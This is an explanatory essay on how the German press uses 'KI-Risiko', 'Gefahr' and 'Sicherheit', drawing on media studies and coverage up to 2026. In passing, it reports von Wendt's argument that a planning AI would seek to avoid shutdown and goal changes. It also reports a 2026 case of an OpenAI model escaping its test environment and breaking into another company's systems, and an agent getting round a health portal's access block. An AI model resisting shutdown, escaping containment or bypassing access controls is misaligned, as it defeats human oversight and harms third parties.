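# "KI-Risiko": how the German press names AI risk, from misuse to existential danger

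## The word "KI-Risiko" and the words used beside it

"KI-Risiko" is German for "AI risk", with KI standing for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (artificial intelligence). The plural is "KI-Risiken", and "Risiken der KI" (risks of AI) means the same. Journalists, officials and companies in Germany use these terms for harms ranging from a leaked customer file to human extinction. English speakers use "AI risk" just as broadly, but they can also sort the harms with the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics". German has no exact equivalent of "AI safety".

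Neither half of the compound is precise. Steinbrueck's *Über "KI" sprechen* (2026), an appeal for more exact terms addressed mainly to journalists, points out that "KI" is an umbrella term for many technologies, applications and products. Roloff, Puhl and colleagues (2025), in *Wahrnehmung der Risikofaktoren von Künstlicher Intelligenz in deutschen Unternehmen*, found that the research literature has no established definition of the whole compound and that most papers on the subject don't define it. Their own study, for the research institute WIK, concerns companies, and its KI-Risiken include compliance breaches and the loss of trade secrets, which harm the firm that uses the software. A politician who uses the same word more likely means harms to citizens.

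Three senses need keeping apart (the sample sentences are invented):

- In the broad sense, a KI-Risiko is any possible harm from AI, from discrimination and fraud to catastrophe. "The insurer lists data leaks and unfair pricing among its KI-Risiken."
- In the narrow sense, it is catastrophic or existential harm, above all from AI that people can no longer control. Existential harm means human extinction, or permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects. "The KI-Risiko, they warned, belongs beside nuclear war."
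- In the legal sense, Risiko is a defined term of the EU AI Act (in German, the KI-Verordnung), which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. "The injury would be serious, but it is so unlikely that the Risiko stays low."

Actual usage can mix these senses. In January 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of an influential AI textbook, told the business daily Handelsblatt that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, put the "Risiko" of human extinction somewhere between 5 and 50 percent. The harm belongs to the narrow sense, but Risiko in that sentence means only its probability. The AI Act's definition also includes severity.

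### Risiko and Gefahr

Risiko entered German in the 16th century from the Italian *rischio*, but its earlier history is disputed. *Einführung zum Thema Risiko* (Türp, 2018) describes a link with cliffs that threatened ships, a likelier one with a Latin verb for quarrelling or resisting, and a possible Arabic origin. *Risiko* (Eichberger, Funke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how different disciplines use the term, traces the concept to medieval Italian marine insurance law. A merchant who insured a cargo had chosen to send it to sea, and this element of choice helps distinguish Risiko from Gefahr ("danger").

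Sociologists distinguish Risiko from Gefahr by who or what people hold responsible for a harm. In *Risk*, Niklas Luhmann treats risk as the possibility that a decision attributable to someone will have unexpected and harmful consequences. Sociologists use Gefahr for harm that people attribute to their environment and to which they are exposed. Eichberger and colleagues write that people experienced hunger, disease and war as Gefahr for thousands of years, whereas much of today's catastrophe looks like the result of human decisions. The same harm can therefore be a Risiko for the company that releases an AI system and a Gefahr for a bystander who had no say in the release. A strict follower of Luhmann would expect "Risiko" in an article about the people who build AI, and would read a headline about the "Gefahr" of runaway AI as treating it like a natural hazard.

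Administrative lawyers distinguish Risiko from Gefahr differently. In German police law, a *konkrete Gefahr* (concrete danger) exists when a situation will, with sufficient probability, damage something the law protects if nobody intervenes. Officers may then act at once, for instance to stop a drunk driver. The greater the expected harm, the lower the probability they need to show. Eichberger and colleagues explain that, on the traditional view, Risiko ranks below Gefahr and allows the state only to take precautions, such as safety requirements for cars or nuclear power stations. *Restrisiko*, the residual risk that everybody has to accept, ranks lowest. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court discussed the remaining uncertainties about experiments at the CERN particle accelerator in these terms, in a case about fears that the experiments could destroy the Earth.

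Other lawyers think that Gefahr and Risiko differ in kind. For them, Gefahr requires established facts and a foreseeable course of events, as when a child runs in front of a car. With Risiko, both are uncertain, as in the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. On this reading, runaway AI is a Risiko, however terrible the forecast outcome. On the traditional reading, a harm as great as extinction should need only a small probability to count as Gefahr. The CERN case suggests that a court might still decline to call runaway AI a Gefahr, by treating the probability as too remote to matter.

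Product-safety law uses the words in another way, closer to how natural scientists use them. There Gefahr is a possible cause of harm, what English-speaking engineers call a hazard, and Risiko combines the likelihood of the hazard taking effect with the severity of the harm. The AI Act follows this pattern. In police law, then, Gefahr is a stronger term than Risiko, whereas a product inspector who finds a Gefahr still has to assess how likely the harm is.

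Little of Luhmann's distinction between "Risiko" and "Gefahr" reaches the newspapers. The Handelsblatt interviewer asked Russell when he became aware of the "Gefahren", and his printed answer speaks of a "Risiko" and of "Risiken", but neither seems to notice a change of subject. In the summary that the Humanistische Union, a civil-rights organisation, printed with Hügel's essay *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“*, scientists likewise see the "Gefahr" that self-improving AI could displace humans, and in the next sentence their public appeals point to the "Risiken". These few texts cannot establish a rule, but it would be unsafe to infer Luhmann's distinction from a journalist's choice of word.

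It is also unclear which word the press prefers. No one seems to have published a count comparing "KI-Risiko" with "KI-Gefahr", or a dated first use of either. The obvious source for such a count is the DWDS, a digital dictionary of German with word statistics from a selection of daily and weekly newspapers. Mattern and Wagner (2026), in *Wie radikal sind die Wirkungen der neuen KI*, used it to trace the phrase "neue KI" (new AI). They found practically no mentions before 2022 and then a steep rise, especially in 2023, which they connect with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The worry is older than the current use of the two compounds. Mattern and Wagner quote a 1984 article in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss daily, on Japan's plans for intelligent computers. Its author mentioned lost jobs, the "Gefahr" that human abilities would wither, and an unexplained "Sicherheitsproblem".

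### "Chancen und Risiken"

German writers very often pair Risiken with Chancen, "opportunities". The pair has a precise meaning in economics, where someone deciding under uncertainty must weigh an action's possible good results against its possible bad ones. Eichberger and colleagues give the example of an investor with 100 units of money who can choose between shares, which will return 140 in a boom and 80 in a recession, and a fixed deposit, which returns 105 either way. An investor who buys the shares for the Chance of 140 also accepts the Risiko of 80.

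In writing about AI, that connection is usually lost. Better tumour detection and forged videos come from different systems, and different people decide about them, so there is no single bet to weigh. Writers instead list benefits on one side and everything unwelcome on the other. Roloff and colleagues introduce their subject this way, setting AI's great potential against data protection and IT security, legal uncertainty, "ethical and existential" questions, and difficulties in handling the systems and their output. Human extinction, if that is what "existential" refers to, appears in the same item as ethics. A writer can make such a list without comparing how likely or severe the risks are, and the plural Risiken makes it easy to add another.

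Roloff and colleagues analysed the annual reports of companies in Germany's main stock indices. They found that 152 companies wrote about AI in their 2024 reports, but only 29 of them (19 percent) named any risks, most often data protection and security. This is KI-Risiko in the broad sense, with a strong commercial slant. Companies have their own reasons to sound confident, which newspapers do not share.

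In 2019, scientists received explicit advice on how to talk about AI risk from NaWik, Germany's national institute for science communication. NaWik ran workshops for young AI researchers at six sites, with funding from the federal research ministry and science journalists among the trainers. The resulting guide, *Risikokommunikation zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, is for researchers who talk to the public, so it offers no definition for newsrooms. It first explains risk as an insurance mathematician would, by the size of a possible loss and the probability that it occurs. It adds that "felt risk" is what counts for citizens, and that this also depends on personal judgement and media coverage. For example, some people see a risk in a diving board at one metre, others only at three. When the guide discusses the public's worries, it lists "Risiken, Gefahren, Bedrohungen" (risks, dangers, threats)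 together.

NaWik wanted scientists to explain both Chancen and Risiken so that listeners could weigh them. Workshop participants ranked "mention the benefits too" among the three most useful of ten tips. Another piece of advice was to express percentages as numbers of people, so a risk of 0.001 percent becomes ten inhabitants of Cologne. This is good advice for a medicine or a self-driving car, where somebody can count cases, but it doesn't help a scientist talk about a catastrophe that has no past cases.

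The guide's choice of topics, which are data, work, autonomous driving, medicine and robotics, points the same way. The researchers considered talk of the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, to be problematic. One example the guide cites is Elon Musk's 2017 warning that AI is a fundamental "Risiko" for the existence of human civilisation. The guide thus acknowledges the narrow sense but steers researchers away from it, on the grounds that AI with general abilities was still far off and that existing systems each solved a limited kind of problem. The advice predates ChatGPT by three years, and general-purpose models have since made the second reason obsolete.

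Even *Kontrollverlust*, "loss of control", has an everyday meaning in the guide. NaWik's foreword uses it for the unease people feel when algorithms influence what they buy, read and watch. In debates about catastrophic AI, the word means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. A survey asking Germans whether they feared *Kontrollverlust* through AI would need to specify which meaning applied.

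### Sicherheit and "AI safety"

The usual German term for "AI safety" is *KI-Sicherheit*, but *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and malfunctions, and "security" for protection against attackers. German speakers can make this difference clear only by adding a qualifier, as in *IT-Sicherheit* or *nationale Sicherheit*. Economists also use *Sicherheit* to mean certainty, so a decision *unter Sicherheit* is one whose outcome the decision-maker knows in advance.

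"Sicherheit" can mean either safety or security, so translators have to choose. Roloff and colleagues publish a summary in both languages, and where the German has "Datenschutz- und Sicherheitsrisiken", the English has "data protection and security risks". Where the German text means safety, it uses the English word, as in "Cyber- und Safety-Bedrohungen" (cyber and safety threats). A reader who sees "KI-Sicherheit" without such clarification may reasonably think of hackers and firewalls, and could mistake an article on research into uncontrollable AI for one on computer security.

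The adjective *sicher* would cause difficulty even with better translation. Russell told Handelsblatt that AI companies should have to prove their systems "sicher", but that it is hard to define what this means for AI. For an aircraft the definition is fairly simple, he said: it should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. An AI system has countless uses and so countless ways of doing harm. He instead proposed "red lines" that a system must never cross, such as copying itself without human permission, passing itself off as a human, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. An English-speaking specialist might file self-copying under loss of control and the weapons advice under misuse or security, but in the German interview a system must avoid both to be "sicher".

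English usage does not always fit this contrast. The International AI Safety Report, an annual survey by a panel of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, has "safety" in its title but a very wide scope. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, mentions malfunctioning AI agents, deepfakes, cyberattacks, possible help with biological weapons, and doctors who became less attentive and worse at detecting tumours after using AI assistance. This official use of "AI safety" is close to the broad sense of KI-Risiko.

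In a stricter use, "AI safety" refers to one side of a division among English-speaking researchers and campaigners. People on the safety side work on catastrophic or uncontrolled AI. They argue that such harm could be irreversible, so the work has to be done before anyone builds a system capable of causing it. The ethics side works on harms from present systems, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Its members argue that these harms already have identifiable victims, and that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from them and lets companies avoid accountability. Safety researchers reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence about much more capable systems, while ethics researchers reply that predictions about such systems are hard to test and easy to exaggerate. The two sides differ mainly over priorities and how far to trust forecasts, and plenty of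 research serves both. For example, a method for finding out why a model rejected a loan application may also help show whether a model is deceiving its operators.

KI-Risiko covers both problems such as biased hiring software and dangers such as human extinction. German has the word KI-Ethik for the first group, but KI-Sicherheit is an unreliable name for the second. The headline "Experten warnen vor KI-Risiken" (experts warn of AI risks) could introduce an article about either, and readers have to look at the harms described in the text to find out which.

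## What studies of German coverage and its readers have measured

A headline about "KI-Risiken" can refer to almost any harm, so the way to find out what German journalists mean by the word is to count the harms in a large number of articles. Communication researchers call this method content analysis, in which people or software record the topic, tone or speakers of each text according to fixed rules. Three such studies together cover German reporting on AI from 2005 to late 2023, with a gap of eleven months in 2022. In all three, business dominates the coverage. None of them counts the word "KI-Risiko", and their categories fit its broad sense much better than its narrow one.

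### Mostly good news, 2005 to 2020

*Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* ("How Germany writes about algorithms"; Fischer and Puschmann 2021) covers the longest period, from January 2005 to June 2020. The study was done for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, and uses texts from national newspapers and magazines, eight specialist websites and Twitter. *Blinde Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* (Hustedt and Overdiek 2021), a policy brief on the same data, gives 17 items a month for 2010 and 498 for 2020, roughly a thirtyfold increase. These figures include writing about AI and algorithms of any kind, so writing about their risks may have grown faster or more slowly.

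Fischer and Puschmann put the size of the collection at about 18,000 texts, while *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) gives over 16,000. The discrepancy probably comes from an error in the original list of newspapers, which has a printed total of 12,993 although its rows add up to 12,043. Adding the 4,917 website texts gives either 17,910 or 16,960. If the rows are right, the collection has just under 17,000 texts, but a row missing from the list would explain the gap equally well. The percentages below would hardly change either way.

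There were too many articles to read, so Fischer and Puschmann began with topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. The researchers choose the number of groups, then read sample texts and name each group.

The material fell into 18 topics. Business topics made up 42.5 percent of it, social and political ones 31.5 percent and technical ones 26 percent. The largest single topic, at 10.2 percent, was IT security. Its characteristic words included "Sicherheit", which was not characteristic of any other topic, as well as "Hacker", "Angriffe" (attacks) and "Verschlüsselung" (encryption). A German reader who takes "KI-Sicherheit" to be about hackers is therefore understanding "Sicherheit" as the newspapers usually use it.

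The same lists contain "Risiko" once, under finance, next to the words for shares, funds and investors. "Gefahr" does not appear. This is weak evidence about how often journalists used these words, since a word used occasionally across many subjects won't make any topic's list. But it suggests that no large block of coverage before mid-2020 had the risks of AI as its main subject.

Three people hand-coded a random sample for tone and individual risks: 150 newspaper texts, 150 texts from the specialist websites and 1,000 tweets. In a trial with 100 texts, two coders agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Opportunities and advantages outweighed risks and problems in 42 percent of the articles, while the reverse was true in 12 percent.

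The 12 percent can leave out articles that mention a risk, because the coders marked a text as neutral if it gave equal weight to good and bad aspects. An article with a long passage on discrimination could still count as neutral or even positive. In a separate count, the coders found 487 mentions of particular opportunities and 227 of particular risks, a ratio of about two to one, compared with three and a half to one when they rated whole articles.

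The sample overrepresents specialist websites, which supplied half of the hand-coded articles but less than a third of the collection. The researchers also picked the Twitter accounts for their interest in AI. Even in the newspapers alone, coverage was mostly positive. The tabloid Bild and the business daily Handelsblatt seemed overwhelmingly positive, while Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) were more balanced. Fischer and Puschmann advise caution about the results for individual papers because each contributed few texts.

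### Which risks the coders could record

The coders worked from a list of eleven risks. Fischer and Puschmann show the results as a bar chart without exact shares, so only the order is clear. From most to least frequent, the risks were:

1. people's lack of skill in dealing with AI
2. lack of oversight
3. opaque systems
4. data protection
5. excessive control by the state or companies
6. discrimination
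7. unclear liability
8. monopolies
9. the replacement of people and loss of jobs
10. efficiency gains that turn into more pressure at work
11. damage to the climate

Lack of skill is an odd risk to top the list, because it is a weakness of users and citizens and becomes harmful only when it keeps them from noticing that a system has gone wrong. A third of the articles made recommendations, and the most common was to teach people more about AI, well ahead of control or regulation. Companies had plenty of opportunity to shape this advice, since business representatives were quoted in 37 percent of the articles, compared with 7 percent for politicians and 4 percent for civil-society groups. Fischer and Puschmann do not rule out that businesses promoted teaching skills because doing so suited their interests.

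In the codebook, "lack of oversight" ("Fehlende Kontrolle/Aufsicht") means something much more ordinary than *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control), despite the similar wording. The codebook's example is an Australian system that automatically sent out payment demands. Thousands of people wrongly received them because nobody was checking the system. Officials could have stopped it at any time, whereas loss of control in the narrow sense means that nobody can.

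The list does not include human extinction or deliberate misuse, such as fraud or forged videos, and it has no category for "other risks". A coder with an article on machines that might wipe out humanity would have had to file it under the replacement of people, for which the codebook's example is a supermarket without cashiers, or tick "no risks named". We therefore can't tell from the study whether the narrow sense was rare in the German press. It could have been measured. An American study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, which Fischer and Puschmann cite, tracked worries about loss of control in the New York Times from 1986 to 2016 and found that they had increased.

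For each text, the coders noted whether the writer mainly used "Algorithmus", "KI" or a related term for the technology, but not whether the writer used "Risiko" or "Gefahr". They also recorded whom the writer held responsible for a risk. This is close to the question Luhmann uses to tell Risiko from Gefahr, but the results chapter gives no figures on responsibility.

### "Future AI", 2018 to 2021

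Kieslich and colleagues did find a category for catastrophe in their work for the Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz, a project that monitors opinion on AI. They analysed 4,968 articles published between 2018 and 2021 in 34 German outlets, including regional papers. Every article had AI in its headline or opening paragraph, which excluded most passing mentions. Using topic modelling, they identified 25 topics, including one they called "Future AI". They described it as covering the distant future, mostly utopias, dystopias and philosophical questions such as superintelligence. Its most distinctive words were those for humanity, consciousness, philosophy and mind, along with the name Hawking.

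"Future AI" made up 2.73 percent of the material and was the main topic of 27 articles. "Ethics", which was chiefly about discrimination by algorithms, made up 3.75 percent and was the main topic of 31. Both got less space than the largest topic, events such as trade fairs and lectures, which made up 5.49 percent. There is little sign here that coverage of extinction is crowding out coverage of present harms, as the ethics side fears.

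The 2.73 percent is only a rough guide to how much the press wrote about existential danger, because the topic also includes hopeful visions and essays on whether machines can think. Some warnings probably fall under other topics. Elon Musk and his ideas feature prominently in "New Technologies" (2.10 percent), and military use of AI has its own topic (2.35 percent). "AI in Fiction" accounts for 4.20 percent, so German newspapers gave more space to AI in novels, films and television series than to its real long-term future.

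Kieslich and colleagues also found that coverage follows events. The number of articles rose from 194 in the first quarter of 2018 to about 350 a quarter after the federal government published its AI strategy at the end of that year. It fell when the pandemic began and recovered in 2021, around the time the AI Act was proposed. The shares measured in these four years are therefore a poor guide to a year with a different kind of news.

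### After ChatGPT, December 2022 to November 2023

In spring 2023, prominent researchers and company heads signed public warnings about advanced AI, including one that named extinction. Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*, examined coverage from the twelve months after the release of ChatGPT. They gathered 2,217 items on AI from nine national outlets, from the left-wing daily taz to the conservative Welt, and coded by hand what had prompted each one.

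| What prompted the item | Share of 2,217 items |
|---|---|
| Statements and opinions on AI, especially its risks and opportunities | 26.9% |
| Use of AI in particular fields | 25.7% |
| News from the AI industry (products, people, finances) | 23.5% |
| Political demands, debates and decisions | 10.1% |
| Misuse of AI | 3.3% |
| Research on AI models | 2.8% |
| Protests and lawsuits | 2.4% |
| Other | 5.2% |

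In the older Bertelsmann sample, new products and applications were by far the most common reason to write about AI. In the other study, arguments about what AI might do formed the largest group after ChatGPT's release. The two studies sort their material differently, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the shift looks plausible.

That largest group is also the least informative about KI-Risiko. It includes a scientist's warning of extinction, a newspaper column about essays written by chatbots, and a manager's praise for a new tool. Its size shows that many people were giving their views on AI, but it doesn't separate the narrow sense of KI-Risiko from the broad one. The figure for misuse covers only the items prompted by a case of misuse, about 70 in all, and articles prompted by something else may well mention fraud or deepfakes.

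Grittmann and colleagues were mainly interested in social justice, which came up in 600 of the items (27.1 percent). The share was much higher in the taz, at 44.5 percent. Many of the 600 items spent only a sentence or two on the subject. The researchers sorted through all of them, analysed 72 closely, and found three main harms in the coverage: unequal effects on work, power through the control of data, and discrimination. Working conditions in poorer countries and AI's energy use received little attention.

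The articles covered work at particular length and predicted that AI would replace office staff, translators, authors and journalists more than manual workers. Job losses had been a rare topic in the Bertelsmann study, but the contrast overstates any change because Grittmann and colleagues selected texts that bore on social justice. The fear of job losses is also much older than this coverage. Grittmann and colleagues cite Martina Heßler's research on West German debates about automation from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which some people feared unemployment and others feared that humans would lose their importance beside machines. The second fear is at least related to the narrow sense of "KI-Risiko".

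The articles usually presented job losses as the inevitable result of technical progress, and only a few mentioned that employers decide whether to replace their staff. In Luhmann's terms, most of these journalists described a Risiko as if it were a Gefahr, a harm that comes from outside.

On data risks, newspapers covered the use of personal information and copyrighted works to train models, as well as surveillance at work. They often had a definite event to report, such as Italy's data protection authority banning ChatGPT or authors and artists suing AI companies. These harms have a date, a place and a plaintiff, so they are easier to report than a danger that may or may not arise in twenty years.

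Grittmann and colleagues also used software to count how often the articles named particular people and organisations. Business accounted for 67 percent of these mentions, politics for 18, science for 13 and trade unions for 2. OpenAI and its head Sam Altman alone made up almost 20 percent. Three of the nine outlets (FAZ, Focus and tagesschau.de) named no non-governmental organisation from the researchers' list. However, a name count is weak evidence of who gets to speak, because an article that attacks OpenAI in every paragraph adds more to the company's total than a respectful interview that names it once. The hand-coded quotations in the Bertelsmann study are better evidence, and business ranks first there too.

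The sponsors' aims help explain why these studies cover the narrow sense so little. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, which published the work of Grittmann and colleagues, is the research foundation of the trade union IG Metall. The study's foreword sets aside "dystopian catastrophe scenarios". Hustedt and Overdiek, writing for Bertelsmann, want politicians to be open about risks without indulging dystopian science-fiction fantasies. NaWik had steered scientists the same way in 2019. The people who drew up the lists of harms were close to what the English-language debate calls the ethics side, and they listed the harms they considered real. That is probably why the only category for catastrophe came from a computer model, which worked without a list.

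Two studies with different definitions of "dystopia" both found few dystopias in the German press. Fischer and Puschmann use the word for a future in which AI displaces people and takes their jobs, while Kieslich and colleagues group it with superintelligence.

The material from the nine outlets ends in November 2023. None of the three studies covers 2025 or 2026, when AI systems had become far more capable and governments were discussing their risks at summits, so the reported shares are not a sound basis for describing today's German press.

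### What coverage does to readers

All three teams assume that newspapers influence what people think about AI. Kieslich and colleagues expect people to take no interest in the subject if the media ignore it, and the foreword to the Bertelsmann study quotes Luhmann's remark that we know what we know about the world through the media. The assumption is reasonable for a technology that few people understood at first hand, but a content analysis cannot test it because it examines only texts.

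A representative 2018 survey by Fischer and Thomas Petersen, which Fischer and Puschmann cite, found that Germans knew little about algorithms, had no firm opinion of them and felt uneasy about their influence on decisions. Nearly two thirds wanted stronger control. Coverage had been largely positive for years, so these findings make it harder to assume that readers simply absorb the tone of their newspapers.

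Hustedt and Overdiek think gaps in the coverage help explain the unease, because people read about new products but learned little about public benefits or political safeguards. They could be right, but the unease could also come from films, bad experiences with software or a general distrust of large companies. Friendly coverage may even have been slowly winning people over. In 2020 the digital industry association Bitkom reported that two thirds of respondents saw positive sides to AI, while three years earlier just under half had seen it as an opportunity. The figures fit all of these explanations because the surveys and the content analyses did not follow the same people.

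An experiment can test whether articles change readers' views. Researchers give one randomly chosen group an article about the risks of AI and another group an article about its opportunities, then ask both the same questions. Any difference beyond chance must come from the articles, although the effect of reading one article in a test is weak evidence of what years of newspaper reading do. For KI-Risiko, the articles and questions would also have to distinguish between harms, because a single question about "Risiken der KI" can't show which harms readers worry about. Someone who reads about biased hiring software may become more worried about discrimination but not about extinction, or may become more suspicious of AI altogether.

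## How individual articles use the word, 2015 to 2026

The narrow sense of KI-Risiko appeared in print in German well before ChatGPT, for instance in a warning by Elon Musk that NaWik's 2019 guide cites. Readers are unlikely to mistake that "Risiko" for the broad sense, because Musk's sentence names the harm. It is harder to tell which sense is meant when a writer doesn't name the harm or uses the word for several harms at once.

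### "Risk of extinction" in German

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A German journalist has three obvious translations for "extinction". *Aussterben* is the biological term, used for the dinosaurs. Its verb takes no object, so a sentence can say that a species died out without mentioning a cause. *Auslöschung* (wiping out) and *Vernichtung* (annihilation) come from verbs that need someone or something to do the killing. *Vernichtung* also recalls the Nazi extermination camps, the *Vernichtungslager*.

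Karl von Wendt avoided all three. He completed a doctorate on AI in 1988, writes novels as Karl Olsberg and runs the blog KI-Risiken.de. He paraphrased the statement in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview with Reinhard Heil for TATuP, a technology assessment journal. In his version, people should take "existential risks" as seriously as the "Gefahren" of a global nuclear war or a pandemic. The English statement uses "risk" for all of these, so "Gefahren" is probably a stylistic choice. "Existential" is a bigger change, because it covers more than extinction.

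By September 2026 several newsrooms had settled on the verb *auslöschen* ("wipe out") for their headlines. The broadcaster n-tv ran Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026), the Schwarzwälder Bote ran *Kann KI die Menschheit auslöschen?*, and the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger ran Schmitz's *Fünf Szenarien, wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte*. In all three, AI is the grammatical subject and the companies that build it are not mentioned. This makes it easier to forget that somebody has to build the system, though the wording is arguably fair because the fear is of a system that acts against its makers' wishes.

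### The dispute in TATuP

Von Wendt told Heil that he belonged to an international community of people concerned with "den Risiken der KI". He said the subject was high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain, but hardly anyone in Germany took it seriously. Heil disagreed, pointing to many statements and studies on "KI-Risiken" by technology-assessment researchers, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations. He accepted that the risks of uncontrollable AI had received less attention. Von Wendt replied that he had meant these grave and even existential risks.

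So the two men agreed about the facts almost at once. Heil had answered a complaint about the narrow sense with evidence about the broad one, understandably, because von Wendt hadn't specified which he meant. The name of von Wendt's blog can be misunderstood in the same way. They still disagreed about the risk itself. Heil called loss of control a "still very speculative" possibility and asked why it was urgent.

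Someone who complains in English that nobody takes "AI risk" seriously can get the same answer. But English speakers also have the term "AI safety", which von Wendt borrows later in the interview when he speaks in German of the "AI Safety Community". He does not translate it as KI-Sicherheit, which readers might have taken to mean computer security.

When Heil then asked for a definition, von Wendt described an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can counter or get around everything people do to correct or stop it. It might do this by being more intelligent than they are, or by spreading through technical infrastructure like a virus.

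Von Wendt expects such behaviour from an AI with any goal, provided it can make plans using a detailed model of the world that includes itself. The AI cannot reach its goal if people switch it off, so avoiding shutdown becomes a sub-goal, as do preventing changes to the goal and gaining influence. He calls these instrumental goals, and they conflict with people's wish to stay in charge. The conflict would matter less if people could specify exactly what they wanted, but he thinks they can't. He says anyone who has had a house built knows how hard it is to tell a contractor what to do, make sure the contractor's interests match their own, and check the result.

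The argument depends on AI that makes long-term plans and pursues them systematically. In 2024 von Wendt said that GPT-4 and Gemini did not yet do this. He also exempted specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold could in theory help someone develop a biological weapon, but he saw no danger that it would ever escape control. An article on "KI-Risiken" could cover both misuse and loss of control without distinguishing them. Because of this difference, von Wendt would halt work on general AI and put the money into systems like AlphaFold.

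### Drones, hackers and the end of humanity in Der Spiegel

The cover of Der Spiegel's issue 10 in 2026 showed a robot's face, half human and half metal skull, with the title "Tödliche Intelligenz" (deadly intelligence). The article inside, by Book, Pfister and Rosenbach, is called *Die Todesmaschine: Gefahren der künstlichen Intelligenz*. Its web address uses "tödliche Risiken" (deadly risks) instead, so "Gefahren" (dangers) and "Risiken" are interchangeable here too.

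Kettemann and Efferenn (2026), two members of HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, answered the Spiegel cover story within weeks in *Forget the "killing machine"*. They list what it groups together: language models that attackers exploit, AI-guided drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets, Chinese robots and an AI that might destroy humanity. They accept that the existing systems deserve scrutiny, but object that the cover story combines all five into one story, in which AI is a single actor on its way to surpassing its creators.

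The objection is strong because the cases go wrong in different ways. A drone that hits its target does what an army wants, a language model that helps a hacker is being misused, and an AI that escapes control does what nobody wants. A weapons treaty would help with the drone but do little about the hacker. Kettemann and Efferenn note that states have been discussing such a treaty at the United Nations since 2014, and that the term they negotiate under, "autonomous weapon systems", never appears in the Spiegel article.

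They also complain that the article quotes probabilities without context. They say it quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 25 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which could be something less than extinction. If both reports are accurate, the Spiegel article used the top of the range and applied it to the worst harm.

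Kettemann and Efferenn reject the idea that AI comes over society like a storm or an earthquake. In effect they draw Luhmann's distinction without using his terms. The headline uses the word Gefahren, but they want readers to see a Risiko that people have decided to take. They go further and argue that machines "do not simply act" and that the agency people see in them is a projection. This became harder to defend later that year, when an OpenAI model got out of its isolated environment during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told it to. OpenAI is still responsible, as Kettemann and Efferenn would insist, but "deployed by people" does not fully describe what happened.

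### September 2026

That break-in was one of the incidents behind a wave of coverage in September 2026. On the 9th the regional daily Ostfriesen-Zeitung ran a report by the news agency dpa headed *KI-Forscher: Künstliche Intelligenz ein Risiko für Menschen* (AI researchers: artificial intelligence a risk to people). The report was about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with the warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the same headline would suit a story about biased hiring software.

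The dpa text uses "Gefahr" in two senses within a few lines. Coxon calls AI that improves itself a central "Gefahr", meaning a cause of harm. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, then puts the "Gefahr" that AI kills humanity in the coming decade at more than ten percent, where the word means probability. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Wie könnte KI uns töten?* uses the clearer "Wahrscheinlichkeit" (probability) for Hubinger's figure, but it changes "more than ten percent" to ten and the coming decade to "soon".

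The first answer to the question in that article's headline, how AI could kill us, is that people could use it for cyberattacks. Three days later the same newspaper, the Walsroder Zeitung, reported King Charles's warning to AI companies under the headline *König Charles warnt vor existenziellen Gefahren durch KI* ("King Charles warns of existential dangers from AI"). The summary beneath it uses the word *Missbrauch* (misuse). Misuse could end in catastrophe, for instance through an engineered disease, so the headline and summary are compatible. Still, a reader who sees only the headline will probably think of machines out of control.

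On the 14th the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk asked whether the end of humanity was near. The summary and opening of its *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) contrast developers who warn of extinction with experts who find this exaggerated, then raise the question of what "Gefahren" (dangers) AI poses. On the 18th several regional outlets carried a report with a similar contrast. The lead of the Rhein-Zeitung's *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) appears word for word under the same title on the portal freenet, and with small changes under a staff writer's name in the Schwarzwälder Bote's *Diese konkreten Gefahren drohen durch Künstliche Intelligenz*. This points to a shared agency text. The label "KORR-Bericht" (correspondent's report) suggests that the agency was dpa but doesn't prove it.

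"Konkrete Gefahren" in that headline means specific dangers, though in police law the phrase means that harm is likely enough for officers to step in. The question in the lead is whether AI will wipe out humanity or whether doomsday scenarios distract from the "real" dangers. This is a false choice, because both could be true, or neither. Calling the other dangers "real" also assumes the answer the article is supposed to find.

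The second dpa report, published in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung on the 24th as *Experten fordern Kurswechsel von KI-Konzernen*, covers the most topics. It opens with experts who demand outside checks on the AI companies, then turns to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had warned the UN Security Council of dangers to all humanity. It later describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look up health statistics and found a way round the block when an Australian government health portal refused it access. It ends with a survey in which 68 percent of German respondents had discussed sensitive subjects with a chatbot, and 51 percent of users feared that companies would turn such conversations into advertising profiles. The meaning of *Sicherheit* changes with the subject. Amodei calls AI the world's greatest "Sicherheitsherausforderung" (safety or security challenge), while the German "Sicherheitsbehörde"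 quoted in the article is the federal office for IT security.

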